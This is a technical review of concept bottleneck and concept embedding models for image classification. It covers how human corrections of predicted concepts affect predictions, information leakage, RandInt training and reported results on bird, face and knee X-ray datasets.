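# Concept embedding models and hierarchical concept embedding models: correcting a classifier through its concepts

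## Classifiers that predict concepts first (2020–2021)

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first predicts properties a person could name and check, and then predicts the class from those properties. Suppose such a model receives a photograph of a raven. It correctly predicts black plumage and a black beak, but it also predicts that the bird is medium-sized, and so it classifies the bird as a crow. A birdwatcher who sees that the bird is large can correct the size, and the model then recomputes the class and predicts "raven". This report is about such corrections, which a person makes while the model is in use. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) explains them with the same pair of birds.

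The intermediate question is often easier than the final one. Many people who could not name a bird's species can say what colour its wings are, and a radiologist who distrusts a model's overall grade for a knee can check whether the X-ray shows a bone spur. Researchers had built such classifiers for faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to class soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by fitting it inside a modern network. They resized one layer to have one unit for each property, and added a training penalty for the difference between each unit's output and its label.

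### The two parts and how to train them

A concept is a human-understandable property of an input, such as "has white wings", which annotators label present or absent. The concept encoder $g$ maps an input $x$ to a predicted value for each of $k$ concepts, and the label predictor $f$ maps those values to a class. The whole model is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. It is called a "bottleneck" because $f$ receives information about the input only through the $k$ values. In this original form, each concept's value is a single number, usually a probability.

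An intervention sets one of those numbers to a chosen value at test time, and the model then recomputes the class. A correction is an intervention that sets the number to the concept's true value. Interventions change only values inside the model, not the bird itself.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the pair. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the true concepts $c$ from images, and $f$ learns to predict the class from the true concepts, so that $f$ first receives predictions from $g$ when the model is in use. In sequential training $g$ learns in the same way, and $f$ then learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise, over the training examples,

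$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ penalises errors about the class $y$, each $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors about one concept, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier with no regard for concepts. As it grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential kind.

This choice matters a good deal for corrections, because a correction gives $f$ a true concept value. With independent training, $f$ is trained only on true values. With sequential or joint training, it is trained on predicted values, which generally have a different distribution.

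### Correcting birds and knees

These classifiers are usually tested on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, describes 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. The annotators were crowdworkers rather than birders, and they disagreed about, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, gave the result to every bird of that species, and kept only the attributes present in at least ten species. That left 112 concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, among others, reuse the same preprocessing. The concept labels in this version of CUB describe how a species usually looks, which is not always what the photograph shows. Caltech also warns that some test photographs may appear in ImageNet, the image collection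 on which Koh and colleagues' bird network was pretrained, so the absolute accuracies may be slightly too high.

Their other task came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which gathers data on patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. It has 36,369 X-rays, each with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and ten graded concepts such as joint-space narrowing and bone spurs. Here the labels belong to the individual image. The model predicts the grade as a number, so the measure of error is the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the true grade. Before any correction, the errors were these:

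| Training | Wrong species, CUB | RMSE of the grade, knees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary classifier, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

So the bottleneck cost nothing on knees. On birds it cost the joint model 2.4 percentage points and the other two more than six.

To measure the effect of corrections, experimenters use the dataset's labels in place of an expert's answers. They replace one predicted concept with its true label on every test image and record the error, then replace two, and so on until they have replaced them all. The plot of error against the number of corrected concepts is called an intervention curve. On CUB, each step corrects a group of concepts, because identifying a wing's colour settles "red wing", "black wing" and the other wing colours at once. Koh and colleagues corrected the bird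 groups in random order. For the knee X-rays, they ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone helped on held-out images, then corrected them in that order.

On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues needed only two corrections to reduce the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model started slightly behind the other two and finished ahead of them once all ten concepts were corrected, as expected, since its label predictor had been trained on true concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. The label predictor of their independent model had an RMSE of 0.44 when given predicted concepts and 0.16 when given the ten true ones. Most of the error therefore arose in the concept encoder and can be removed by correcting concepts. The remaining 0.16 can't, because it comes from the label predictor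 or from information the ten concepts leave out.

Corrections also improved the independent and sequential bird models, but the gain became large only after corrections to several groups of concepts. The random order of the groups must be part of the reason, since many of them would have been irrelevant to the bird in the image.

Correcting concepts did not improve every model. A joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$, which favoured the grade heavily over the concepts, got slightly worse when true concept values replaced its predictions. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor for the knees with a linear one, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain. On birds, the joint model did not improve with correction, although it was the most accurate of the three bottleneck models beforehand.

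They traced part of the bird result to that model's label predictor, which took raw scores as input rather than probabilities. A raw score has no natural value for "present" or "absent", so they used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they trained another joint model whose label predictor took probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

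The joint bird model had the lowest concept error of the three, 3.1% against 3.4% for the other two, yet it was the only one that did not respond to corrections. Koh and colleagues concluded that a model's accuracy on classes and concepts is not enough to predict how it will respond to corrections.

The bird curves are also optimistic, as they acknowledge, because the simulated expert never errs and every bird of a species has the same labels. When a photograph did not show the relevant body part, the experimenters left the concept unchanged according to the main text, but set it to "absent" according to the appendix. Setting it to "absent" would sometimes contradict the species-wide label that the model had learned from.

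### What the labels leave out and the numbers let in

A correction can supply only what the concepts express. If size is removed from the list of concepts for the crow and the raven, the two species share every remaining label, black plumage and black beak. Even if a person corrects every concept on every photograph, the label predictor will still receive the same list for both birds. This concept set is incomplete, meaning it does not contain all the information needed to predict the class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the condition for a complete set as $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that once the concepts $C$ are known, the image $X$ adds almost no information about the class $Y$. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real datasets rarely meet this condition because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every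 concept that a future task will need.

A model with an incomplete set of concepts can still score well, because the numbers in its bottleneck can carry more information than the concept labels. Suppose the encoder tends to give "black plumage" a probability of 0.73 on crows and 0.95 on ravens, because of some difference in sheen or posture. The label is "present" for both species, so it cannot distinguish them, but a label predictor trained on the probabilities can do so with a threshold of 0.85. Information in a concept's representation beyond what its true label carries is called leakage. In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation, a concept leaks information about the class when $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, meaning its predicted value $\hat{C}_i$ is more informative about the class than its true label $C_i$. A concept can leak information about another concept in the same way.

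If someone then corrects the concept on a photograph of a crow, its value rises from 0.73 to the true value of 1. That crosses the line between the two classes, so a true correction changes the prediction from "crow" to "raven" and makes it wrong. Something similar may explain why the jointly trained knee model got worse, although Koh and colleagues established only that its concepts were poorly aligned with the true ones.

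Margeloiu and colleagues looked for leakage by training knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck, for each of the ten concepts in turn. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. If the bottleneck passed on only the concept, a model should do about as well as the oracle. Joint models did far better, with an RMSE of 0.44 to 0.50 against 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. One of them reached 0.44 with a concept whose true value gives 0.80, and a joint model with all ten concepts was only slightly better, at 0.42. The single predicted value evidently carried most of the information about disease severity that the network could extract.

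Sequential and independent models stayed close to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only kind that delivers the benefits claimed for concept bottleneck models. But their table also shows that correcting a concept can make the independent model worse. The oracle uses that model's label predictor, so the gap between the two is the effect of correcting the model's only concept. For three of the ten concepts, the correction clearly raised the error, from 0.58 to 0.62, from 0.65 to 0.70 and from 0.68 to 0.72. A plausible reason is that a radiologist's score moves in whole steps, while a predicted score can fall between them and follow the severity more finely. Independent training doesn't reward leakage, but the predicted score can still contain more information than the radiologist's score.

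Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to see which parts of the image the models used to predict each concept. In both joint and independent models, the maps highlighted the entire bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg color". This is weaker evidence than the one-concept test, because the group itself doubts that saliency methods suit these models. The labels could also explain the results, because when every bird of a species has the same concept values, a model can predict leg colour from any feature that helps identify the species.

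Leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained without any knowledge of the task, so joint training cannot be its only cause. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained models to tell odd from even numbers in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, which made both concepts false for every image. A classifier that used the true concept labels could therefore do no better than chance, 50%, but a sequentially trained model reached 69%.

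Their explanation is that a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary for the concept, and that distance varies from image to image even when the answer is always "no". The predicted value for "is a 4" had a −0.72 correlation with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The probabilities for the two concepts formed a crude, compressed representation of the image, even though the concepts had nothing to do with the task.

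Concepts with no meaning have the same effect. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images with random planes, used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept, and again predicted odd or even. With one random concept, accuracy was 55.8% using the yes/no labels and 59.2% using the predicted probabilities. With a hundred, it was 78.3% and 92.4%. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1, as some bottleneck models do, therefore removes much of the extra information, but a long list of yes/no answers can still describe an image fairly well, even if the questions are random.

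The experiment closest to the crow and the raven used artificial data. Each example came from three independent random numbers, the concepts were "the first is positive", "the second is positive" and "the third is positive", and the class was whether at least two of them held. Mahinpei and colleagues then withheld the third concept. The remaining two agree half the time, and when they do, they determine the class. When they disagree, the class depends on the third, so a guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy from the two labels is therefore 75%, which is what a network given those labels achieved (the paper puts the ceiling at about 83%, apparently a slip). The jointly trained bottleneck model exceeded 90%. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.999, against 0.875 for the labels. Each of the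 two numbers in its bottleneck also encoded part of the missing concept and predicted it with a ROC-AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

If a person supplied the true values of both concepts, those values would replace the two numbers that also carried information about the third. The label predictor would then have only the two concept labels to use, so its accuracy could not exceed 75%, even though the corrections were right.

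### Room for what nobody labelled

One remedy is to store the missing information separately. A hybrid concept bottleneck model has $k$ numbers with concept labels and another $\gamma$ without, which training can fill with whatever helps predict the class. This is meant to keep the missing information from leaking into the labelled numbers.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried the smallest version on their artificial data, with two labelled numbers and one free one. The free number's ROC-AUC for the missing concept was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across runs, so it had captured the concept in some runs but not in others. The two labelled numbers still leaked information about the missing concept, predicting it with ROC-AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.69.

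Adding more free numbers restores the accuracy. In tests by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, hybrid models matched or beat classifiers without concepts. But the free numbers have no names, so nobody can correct them, and the label predictor may come to rely on them for the same information that a person is trying to correct. Koh and colleagues had warned in 2020 that any side route from the image to the class would have this defect. When the birdwatcher sets the size to "large", for example, the unlabelled numbers still describe a crow, and the prediction doesn't change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who went on to give each concept its own vector, found that correcting concepts in hybrid models had little effect.

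## Concept embedding models: two vectors for each concept (2022)

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept the extra capacity of a hybrid model but divided it among the concepts. In their concept embedding model (CEM), each concept has its own vector, which was 16 numbers long in the tests on photographs. Correcting a concept changes its whole vector.

If the model represents "black plumage" by a probability, anyone can correct it to 1. If it uses a vector of 16 learned numbers, nobody knows which values mean "present". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say in the notes to their released code that they compute two vectors for each concept to make corrections possible. One vector represents the concept as present and the other represents it as absent. A single probability sets how much of each the model uses, so a person corrects only that probability.

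### From the image to the class

The model starts with a backbone $\psi$, an ordinary image network that turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $h = \psi(x)$, called the latent code. For birds and faces, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, and resized its last layer to output 16 numbers.

For each concept $i$, two small layers then compute the "present" vector and the "absent" vector from that code:

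$$\hat{c}_i^+ = a(W_i^+ h + b_i^+), \qquad \hat{c}_i^- = a(W_i^- h + b_i^-).$$

The weights $W$ and $b$ are used only for that concept. The function $a$ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Both vectors have $m$ numbers, and the model computes both for every image, whether or not the bird has the property. Each generator has only one layer, which limits the growth in parameters when there are many concepts.

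A scoring function then joins the two vectors end to end and computes the probability that the concept is present:

$$\hat{p}_i = \sigma\big(W_s\,[\hat{c}_i^+, \hat{c}_i^-] + b_s\big),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All concepts share the same $W_s$ and $b_s$. Training therefore has to arrange every pair of vectors so that the same weighted sum reveals whether the concept is present, be it a wing colour or a beak shape.

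The probability now sets the proportions of a mixture:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^-.$$

This mixture is the concept embedding. The model joins the $k$ embeddings end to end into a bottleneck of $k \cdot m$ numbers, or 1,792 for the 112 bird concepts. The label predictor $f$ is a single linear layer, so each class score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

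Training adjusts all of these parts together to minimise the average over the training examples of

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(g(x))\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{concept}}\big(c, \hat{p}(x)\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the whole bottleneck, and each loss is a cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. This is joint training again, with $\alpha$ in the place of $\lambda$. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 for birds and 1 for faces. The default in their released code is 0.01, so anyone who trains a CEM without changing it puts far less pressure on concept accuracy than the paper did.

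The added parameters are few compared with the backbone. With $m = 16$ and a latent code of 16 numbers, the two generators for one concept have $2 \times 16 \times 17 = 544$ parameters, or 60,928 for 112 concepts. The shared scoring function has 33 parameters. The label predictor for 200 species has 358,600, against 22,600 in a model with one number per concept. Together these parts have about 420,000 parameters, roughly 2% of the 21 million or so in ResNet-34. But the generators grow with the length of the latent code, and if $h$ had 1,000 numbers, the usual output of ResNet-34, they would need 3.6 million parameters.

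Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that one pass through the bird or face data took less than 10% longer, and that the number of passes did not differ significantly. They also found little benefit in vectors longer than about 8 to 16 numbers, so a larger task does not necessarily need longer vectors.

### A correction worked by hand

Suppose a model with one concept, "large", is given a photograph of a raven, and each of its concept vectors has two numbers. The model computes $\hat{c}^+ = (2, 0)$, $\hat{c}^- = (0, 1)$ and $\hat{p} = 0.1$, so it has failed to recognise that the bird is large. The class score is the first number in the mixture minus the second. A positive score means "raven" and a negative one means "crow".

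The mixture is

$$0.1 \times (2, 0) + 0.9 \times (0, 1) = (0.2,\ 0.9),$$

and the score is $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$, so the model predicts "crow". A birdwatcher corrects the concept by setting $\hat{p}$ to 1. The mixture becomes $(2, 0)$, the score rises to 2 and the prediction changes to "raven". The two vectors are the same as before, and only their proportions have changed.

For any probability $p$ the score in this example is $2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$, so the class changes at $p = 1/3$. More generally, let $w$ be the weights that a linear label predictor gives to one concept's vector. Correcting that concept to "present" changes the class score by

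$$(1 - \hat{p})\; w \cdot (\hat{c}^+ - \hat{c}^-),$$

which here is $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. The first factor is small when the model was already nearly certain that the concept was present. The second is zero when the label predictor scores the two vectors alike, and in that case even a gross mistake about the concept can be corrected without any effect on the class.

The joint loss does not prevent this. When the model trains with that loss on the raven photograph, the label predictor receives a mixture that is nine-tenths "absent" vector, and training adjusts the model to predict the right species from that mixture. The label predictor might not receive the pure "present" vector for such an image until somebody corrects the concept.

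### Random corrections during training

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore make corrections during training as well. Their method, RandInt, considers each concept separately and, with probability $p_{\text{int}}$, replaces its predicted probability with the true label $c_i$:

$$\hat{c}_i = \begin{cases} c_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - c_i)\, \hat{c}_i^- & \text{with probability } p_{\text{int}}, \\ \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^- & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

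They set $p_{\text{int}}$ to 0.25, which replaces an average of 28 of the 112 bird concepts, chosen at random each time. In use, the model relies on its own probabilities except where a person corrects them.

The replacement also changes what each vector learns. Training works by gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. Let $q$ be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the mixed vector. Without a replacement, the "present" vector receives

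$$\hat{p}\, q + \big(q \cdot (\hat{c}^+ - \hat{c}^-)\big)\, \frac{\partial \hat{p}}{\partial \hat{c}^+}.$$

The first term is its share of the mixture. The second arises because changing the vector also changes the probability. The "absent" vector receives $(1 - \hat{p})\,q$ and a similar second term. In the raven example, nine-tenths of the direct signal goes to the "absent" vector, even though the bird is large.

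When RandInt replaces 0.1 with 1, the mixture is the "present" vector. That vector receives all of $q$, and the "absent" vector receives nothing from the task loss. The second terms disappear because the probability in the mixture is now a fixed label. The concept loss still uses the predicted probability of 0.1 and adjusts both vectors.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt with dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step and so, in effect, averages over very many smaller networks. RandInt makes a random choice for each of $k$ concepts, so there are $2^k$ possible patterns, and they describe the trained CEM as an average over that many models. In each model, some of the vectors learn from both the task and the concept labels, while others learn from the concept labels alone. The comparison is imperfect because RandInt supplies correct concept labels,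 whereas dropout removes information.

In a scalar model, which has one number per concept, RandInt is more like ordinary dropout. It replaces the predicted number with a constant, so no gradient from the task loss passes through it to the concept encoder. If the concepts are incomplete, the label predictor may also learn to rely less on each of them. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried RandInt on scalar models, it seemed to hurt them on faces, where the concepts were incomplete, and helped slightly on birds. In a CEM, the vector left after the replacement still depends on the image, so the task loss can keep training the layer that generates it.

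Raising $p_{\text{int}}$ on the bird task slightly lowered accuracy before correction but made corrections more effective, and this gain levelled off at around $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that replacing 25% of the concepts during training helped CEMs.

Espinosa Zarlenga later described the goal of such training in a form that applies to any concept bottleneck model. The model should have a low error when every concept has its true value, which means minimising

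$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{task}}\big(y,\, f(g(x \mid C := c))\big)\Big],$$

where $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the bottleneck after correcting all the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that RandInt does this implicitly. It is a loose approximation when there are many concepts, since training that replaces a random quarter of 112 concepts will practically never replace all of them at once. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) adds a component that chooses which concepts to correct next.

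A low $L_{\text{int}}$ does not guarantee that the label predictor responds to the corrected concept. The encoder could store a second copy of "large" in another concept's vector, and the label predictor could use that copy instead. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training tends to find simpler solutions, and that using the vector the correction changes is simpler than learning to store the same information twice.

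RandInt may also have an unwanted effect. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) point out that it rewards the model for putting class information into whichever vector agrees with the true label. For the concept "large", that is the "present" vector if the bird is large and the "absent" vector if it is small. They call the resulting difference alignment leakage. They found it in CEMs trained on CUB and on one artificial dataset, but not on three others, and it was stronger when the concept loss and $p_{\text{int}}$ were high.

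A correction could then help partly because it selects the vector with more information, and not because the label predictor has learned what the concept implies. This advantage might also be least reliable where people need it. The generators use only the image, so if the model misjudged the bird's size from the image, they may have put the richer information in the wrong vector, and the correction would discard it.

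### A constant or a vector from the image

In a scalar model, correcting a concept to "present" sets its value to 1, regardless of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues call this a global constant change in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). Once a person has corrected every concept, the bottleneck contains only the concept labels.

In a CEM, the correction selects $\hat{c}_i^+(x)$, which the model has computed from this particular image. The difference is visible in how much the class score changes when a person corrects a concept to "present", assuming a linear label predictor in both models:

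| Model | Change in the class score |
|---|---|
| One number per concept | $(1 - \hat{p}_i)\, w_i$ |
| CEM | $(1 - \hat{p}_i)\; w_i \cdot \big(\hat{c}_i^+(x) - \hat{c}_i^-(x)\big)$ |

The scalar model has one weight for each concept and class, so the correction always moves the score in the same direction. In a CEM, the equivalent of this weight varies with the image and can change sign.

This lets a CEM keep information that the concept labels lack. If the list of concepts leaves out size, for example, the crow and the raven share every remaining label. Suppose the "present" vector for "black plumage" is $(2, 0)$ on a photograph of a raven and $(1, 2)$ on a photograph of a crow. If a person sets the concept to "present" on both photographs, the scoring rule from above gives 2 for the raven and −1 for the crow, and the model classifies both correctly. A true correction erased the difference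 between the birds in the earlier scalar example, but here the vectors preserve it.

This leakage is deliberate, and the face task in the 2022 paper was built to require it. The task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no attributes each. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the eight attributes closest to an even split and made every combination of them a class, which gives $2^8 = 256$ classes, but used only six of the eight as concepts. If a person supplies all six true labels, four classes remain possible, and a model given only those labels has to guess among them. A CEM still has six vectors of 16 numbers, all computed from the photograph, and any of them may contain information about the two missing attributes.

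Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete concept set must take information about the class from outside the concept labels, and that a correction must not overwrite this information. A CEM preserves it during a correction by replacing one image-dependent vector with another.

Because of the same property, a correction leaves part of the original error in place. Suppose a shadow makes the raven look small, so the latent code $h$ resembles that of a smaller bird. When the birdwatcher corrects the size, the model switches to the "present" vector, but it computed that vector from the same misleading $h$. If the vector is $(0.5, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$, the score after the correction is −0.5, and the model still predicts "crow". The correction also leaves both vectors unchanged, so if the scoring function ran on them again, it would return the same low probability for "large".

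The vectors for the other concepts also come from $h$, and the correction doesn't update them. In the bird and face models, as the paper describes them, $h$ and each vector have 16 numbers, so a single generator could, in principle, pass on everything in $h$. Even after a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor may still receive most of what the backbone got right and wrong about the image. On a clear photograph, this information can help the prediction more than it hurts. On noisy images, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues found that it prevents corrections from having their full effect.

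*V-CEM* (2025) adds a training penalty on the concept vectors. When the penalty's weight is zero, the vectors are as unconstrained as in a CEM, and as the weight increases, the model behaves more like a scalar bottleneck model.

### What the probabilities explain

A person using a CEM sees a probability for each concept, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2022) present these probabilities as the explanation of the model's prediction. But the label predictor takes the mixed vectors as input, and the probabilities affect it only by setting the proportions of each mixture. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in a CEM takes place in the vectors, and that the design favours accuracy over interpretability.

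How much this matters depends on how tightly the concept labels control the vectors. According to the 2022 paper, the concepts supervise the whole embedding. The concept loss does adjust the generators of both vectors, but only through $\hat{p}_i$, which depends on one weighted sum of the 32 numbers in the pair. The vectors can therefore vary in 31 independent directions without changing the concept loss or the displayed probability, and training on the task loss can change them along any of these directions. Parisini and colleagues point out more generally that the two vectors can carry an arbitrary amount of other information as long as they predict the concept.

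Two images can therefore have identical concept probabilities and receive different classes, as the crow and the raven do after both have "black plumage" set to 1. In a scalar model with a linear label predictor, a user can multiply each probability by its weight to see how much the concept contributed to a class score. A CEM has no such fixed weight, because the contribution depends on vectors that the user doesn't see.

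Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the risk of leakage in concept-based models. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in its representation of tumour grade, a doctor who checks the grade has not checked all the information behind the recommendation. If the doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade's clinical meaning.

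Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts also explain their judgements partially. On this view, the incomplete concept set causes the gap, so a model without leakage couldn't fully explain its predictions either, and it would be less accurate.

That claim is right about the class itself, but less convincing about the model's output. When a scalar model passes only yes/no values to its label predictor, those values fully determine the prediction, so a user can retrace it even if it is poor. With a CEM, the user can't tell from the probabilities how much of a prediction came from the listed concepts and how much came from other information in the concepts' vectors.

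The probabilities are still a reasonable guide to what the model has predicted about each concept, and so to which concepts a person might want to correct. To see how much a concept matters for a particular image, the user can set its probability to 0 and then to 1 and compare the class scores. In the worked example, doing this for "large" gives scores of −1 and 2. The difference of 3 is the effect of replacing one whole vector with the other, so it includes the effect of any information in the vectors besides the bird's size.

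## What the first experiments with concept embeddings found (2022, re-examined in 2025)

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the CEM on three artificial tasks and two collections of photographs. In the first artificial task, XOR, each example is a pair of random numbers between 0 and 1. The two concepts are whether each number exceeds 0.5, and the class is whether exactly one of them does. In the second, Trigonometry, the model receives seven numbers computed from three hidden ones. The concepts are the signs of the hidden numbers, and the class is whether the sum of the first two is positive. The third, Dot, uses two random arrows in a plane. The concepts are whether each arrow points within 90 degrees of a fixed reference direction, and the class is whether the two arrows point within 90 degrees of each other.

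The photographs showed birds from CUB, with all 112 concepts, and faces from CelebA, with six of the eight attributes that define its 256 classes. To save computing time, the group kept only every twelfth face, about 16,900, and shrank each to 64 by 64 pixels.

The researchers compared the CEM with four other models. Two were jointly trained scalar models, a "Boolean" one that rounds each concept's probability to 0 or 1 and a "fuzzy" one that passes on the probability itself. The third was a hybrid model with as many numbers in its bottleneck as the CEM, and the fourth was a network of the same size trained without concept labels. Every model had a linear label predictor. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

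### Accuracy before any intervention

These were the average percentages of correct classes:

| Task | No concepts | Boolean | Fuzzy | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

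According to the paper's text, the CEM's largest lead over the scalar models is 45 points, on Dot, and its lead over the network without concepts is 5 points, on CelebA. The figures in the paper's appendix give leads of about 49 and 3.8 points.

The scalar models did little better than chance on XOR, even though its two concepts determine the class, because a linear label predictor can't compute "exactly one of the two" from two values. The CEM's label predictor is linear too, but its vectors come from the whole input, so the encoder can compute the answer and store it in them. On Dot, a label predictor could reach 75% accuracy from the true concept labels, but only if it could compute whether the two labels agree, which a linear one can't. The 49-point gap on that task is therefore due partly to missing information and partly to a label predictor that is too simple. On Trigonometry, the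 labels also allow about 75%, but the fuzzy model reached 98.4%, so leakage through ordinary probabilities was enough on that task.

On the photographs, the CEM had the highest average accuracy, but the hybrid model was within half a point of it on faces. On birds, the hybrid's results varied so much between runs that its 95% interval, 64.3% to 77.7%, overlaps the CEM's. Several of the published intervals have zero width, which is implausible for five separate runs, so small differences are weak evidence. The bird network without concepts is also a weak baseline, because its 73.4% accuracy is nine points below the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues got from an ordinary classifier in 2020.

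### What the vectors contain

All the concept models predicted the concepts about equally well, but concept accuracy measures only the displayed probability. To evaluate a whole vector, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues devised the concept alignment score. They take one concept, such as "has white wings", collect its vector for every test image, and use a clustering algorithm to sort the images into groups with similar vectors. If the vectors represent the concept well, each group should contain only birds with white wings or only birds without them. For concept $i$, the homogeneity of the groups is

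$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)}{H(C_i)},$$

where $H(C_i)$ is the uncertainty about the concept's true label and $H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)$ is what remains of it once the image's group is known. Perfectly pure groups give 1, and groups that reveal nothing about the label give 0. If half the birds have white wings and two equal groups are each 90% pure, $h$ is about 0.53. The concept alignment score is the average of $h$ over all concepts and over many different numbers of groups.

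On a scale of 0 to 100, the CEM scored 86.1 on birds and 79.5 on faces, against 83.2 and 77.5 for the hybrid model and 80.8 and 75.6 for the fuzzy one. But the network without concepts scored 82.1 on birds, more than either scalar model, although it had trained on no concept labels. The group's explanation is that many bird concepts are tied to particular species, so groups of the same species are also pure in their concepts. A vector that identified only the species could therefore score very well on birds. On faces, where each concept is balanced across the classes, the network without concepts came last with 71.7.

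A high score means that the concept's label can be recovered from the vector. The vector may still contain any amount of other information, and the label predictor may ignore the concept. The comparison with the hybrid model is also uneven, because the group defined a concept's representation in that model as all the free numbers plus the concept's own probability. On CUB, each representation therefore has 1,681 numbers, and only the probability differs between concepts.

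During training, the group also estimated how much information the bottleneck contained about the input and the class. Information about the input kept rising in the CEM and the hybrid model, whereas the scalar models lost some of it. This fits the idea that vectors needn't discard useful details. But such estimates depend on the number of dimensions, and Parisini and colleagues warn against comparing them between representations of different sizes, such as single numbers and vectors.

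Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested whether the vectors capture concepts left out of training. They trained a CEM and a hybrid model on a random 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then trained a linear classifier to predict each of the other 84 from the trained model's bottleneck. The average accuracy was 94.33% with the CEM and 91.83% with the hybrid, which they took as a sign that the CEM's vectors are more interpretable. It is hard to judge how good 94% is, because they don't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. Since every bird of a species has the same labels, a bottleneck that identifies the species also reveals all 84 concepts. The result could equally be evidence of leakage, because vectors meant to represent 28 concepts also held a good deal of information about the rest.

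Maps of the vectors for a single concept support the same conclusion. For "has white wings", the vectors for birds with white wings formed one clear cluster and those for birds without them formed another, but each cluster contained smaller ones. A bird's vector tended to be closest to those of other birds of the same species. The researchers described this as a hierarchy, with the concept at the first level and the class at the second. Later work drew sub-concepts from the smaller clusters.

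Parisini and colleagues measured this structure in 2025. Across a range of CEMs and datasets, class accuracy rose with the amount of information about the class in the vectors but did not correlate with concept accuracy. Giving the concept labels more weight in training, or using RandInt more often, made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others. In scalar models, by contrast, giving the concept labels more weight generally reduced leakage.

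### Right and wrong interventions

In the intervention experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues changed randomly chosen concepts, one at a time for images of faces and one group of related concepts at a time for images of birds. They published the results as curves, without a table of numbers.

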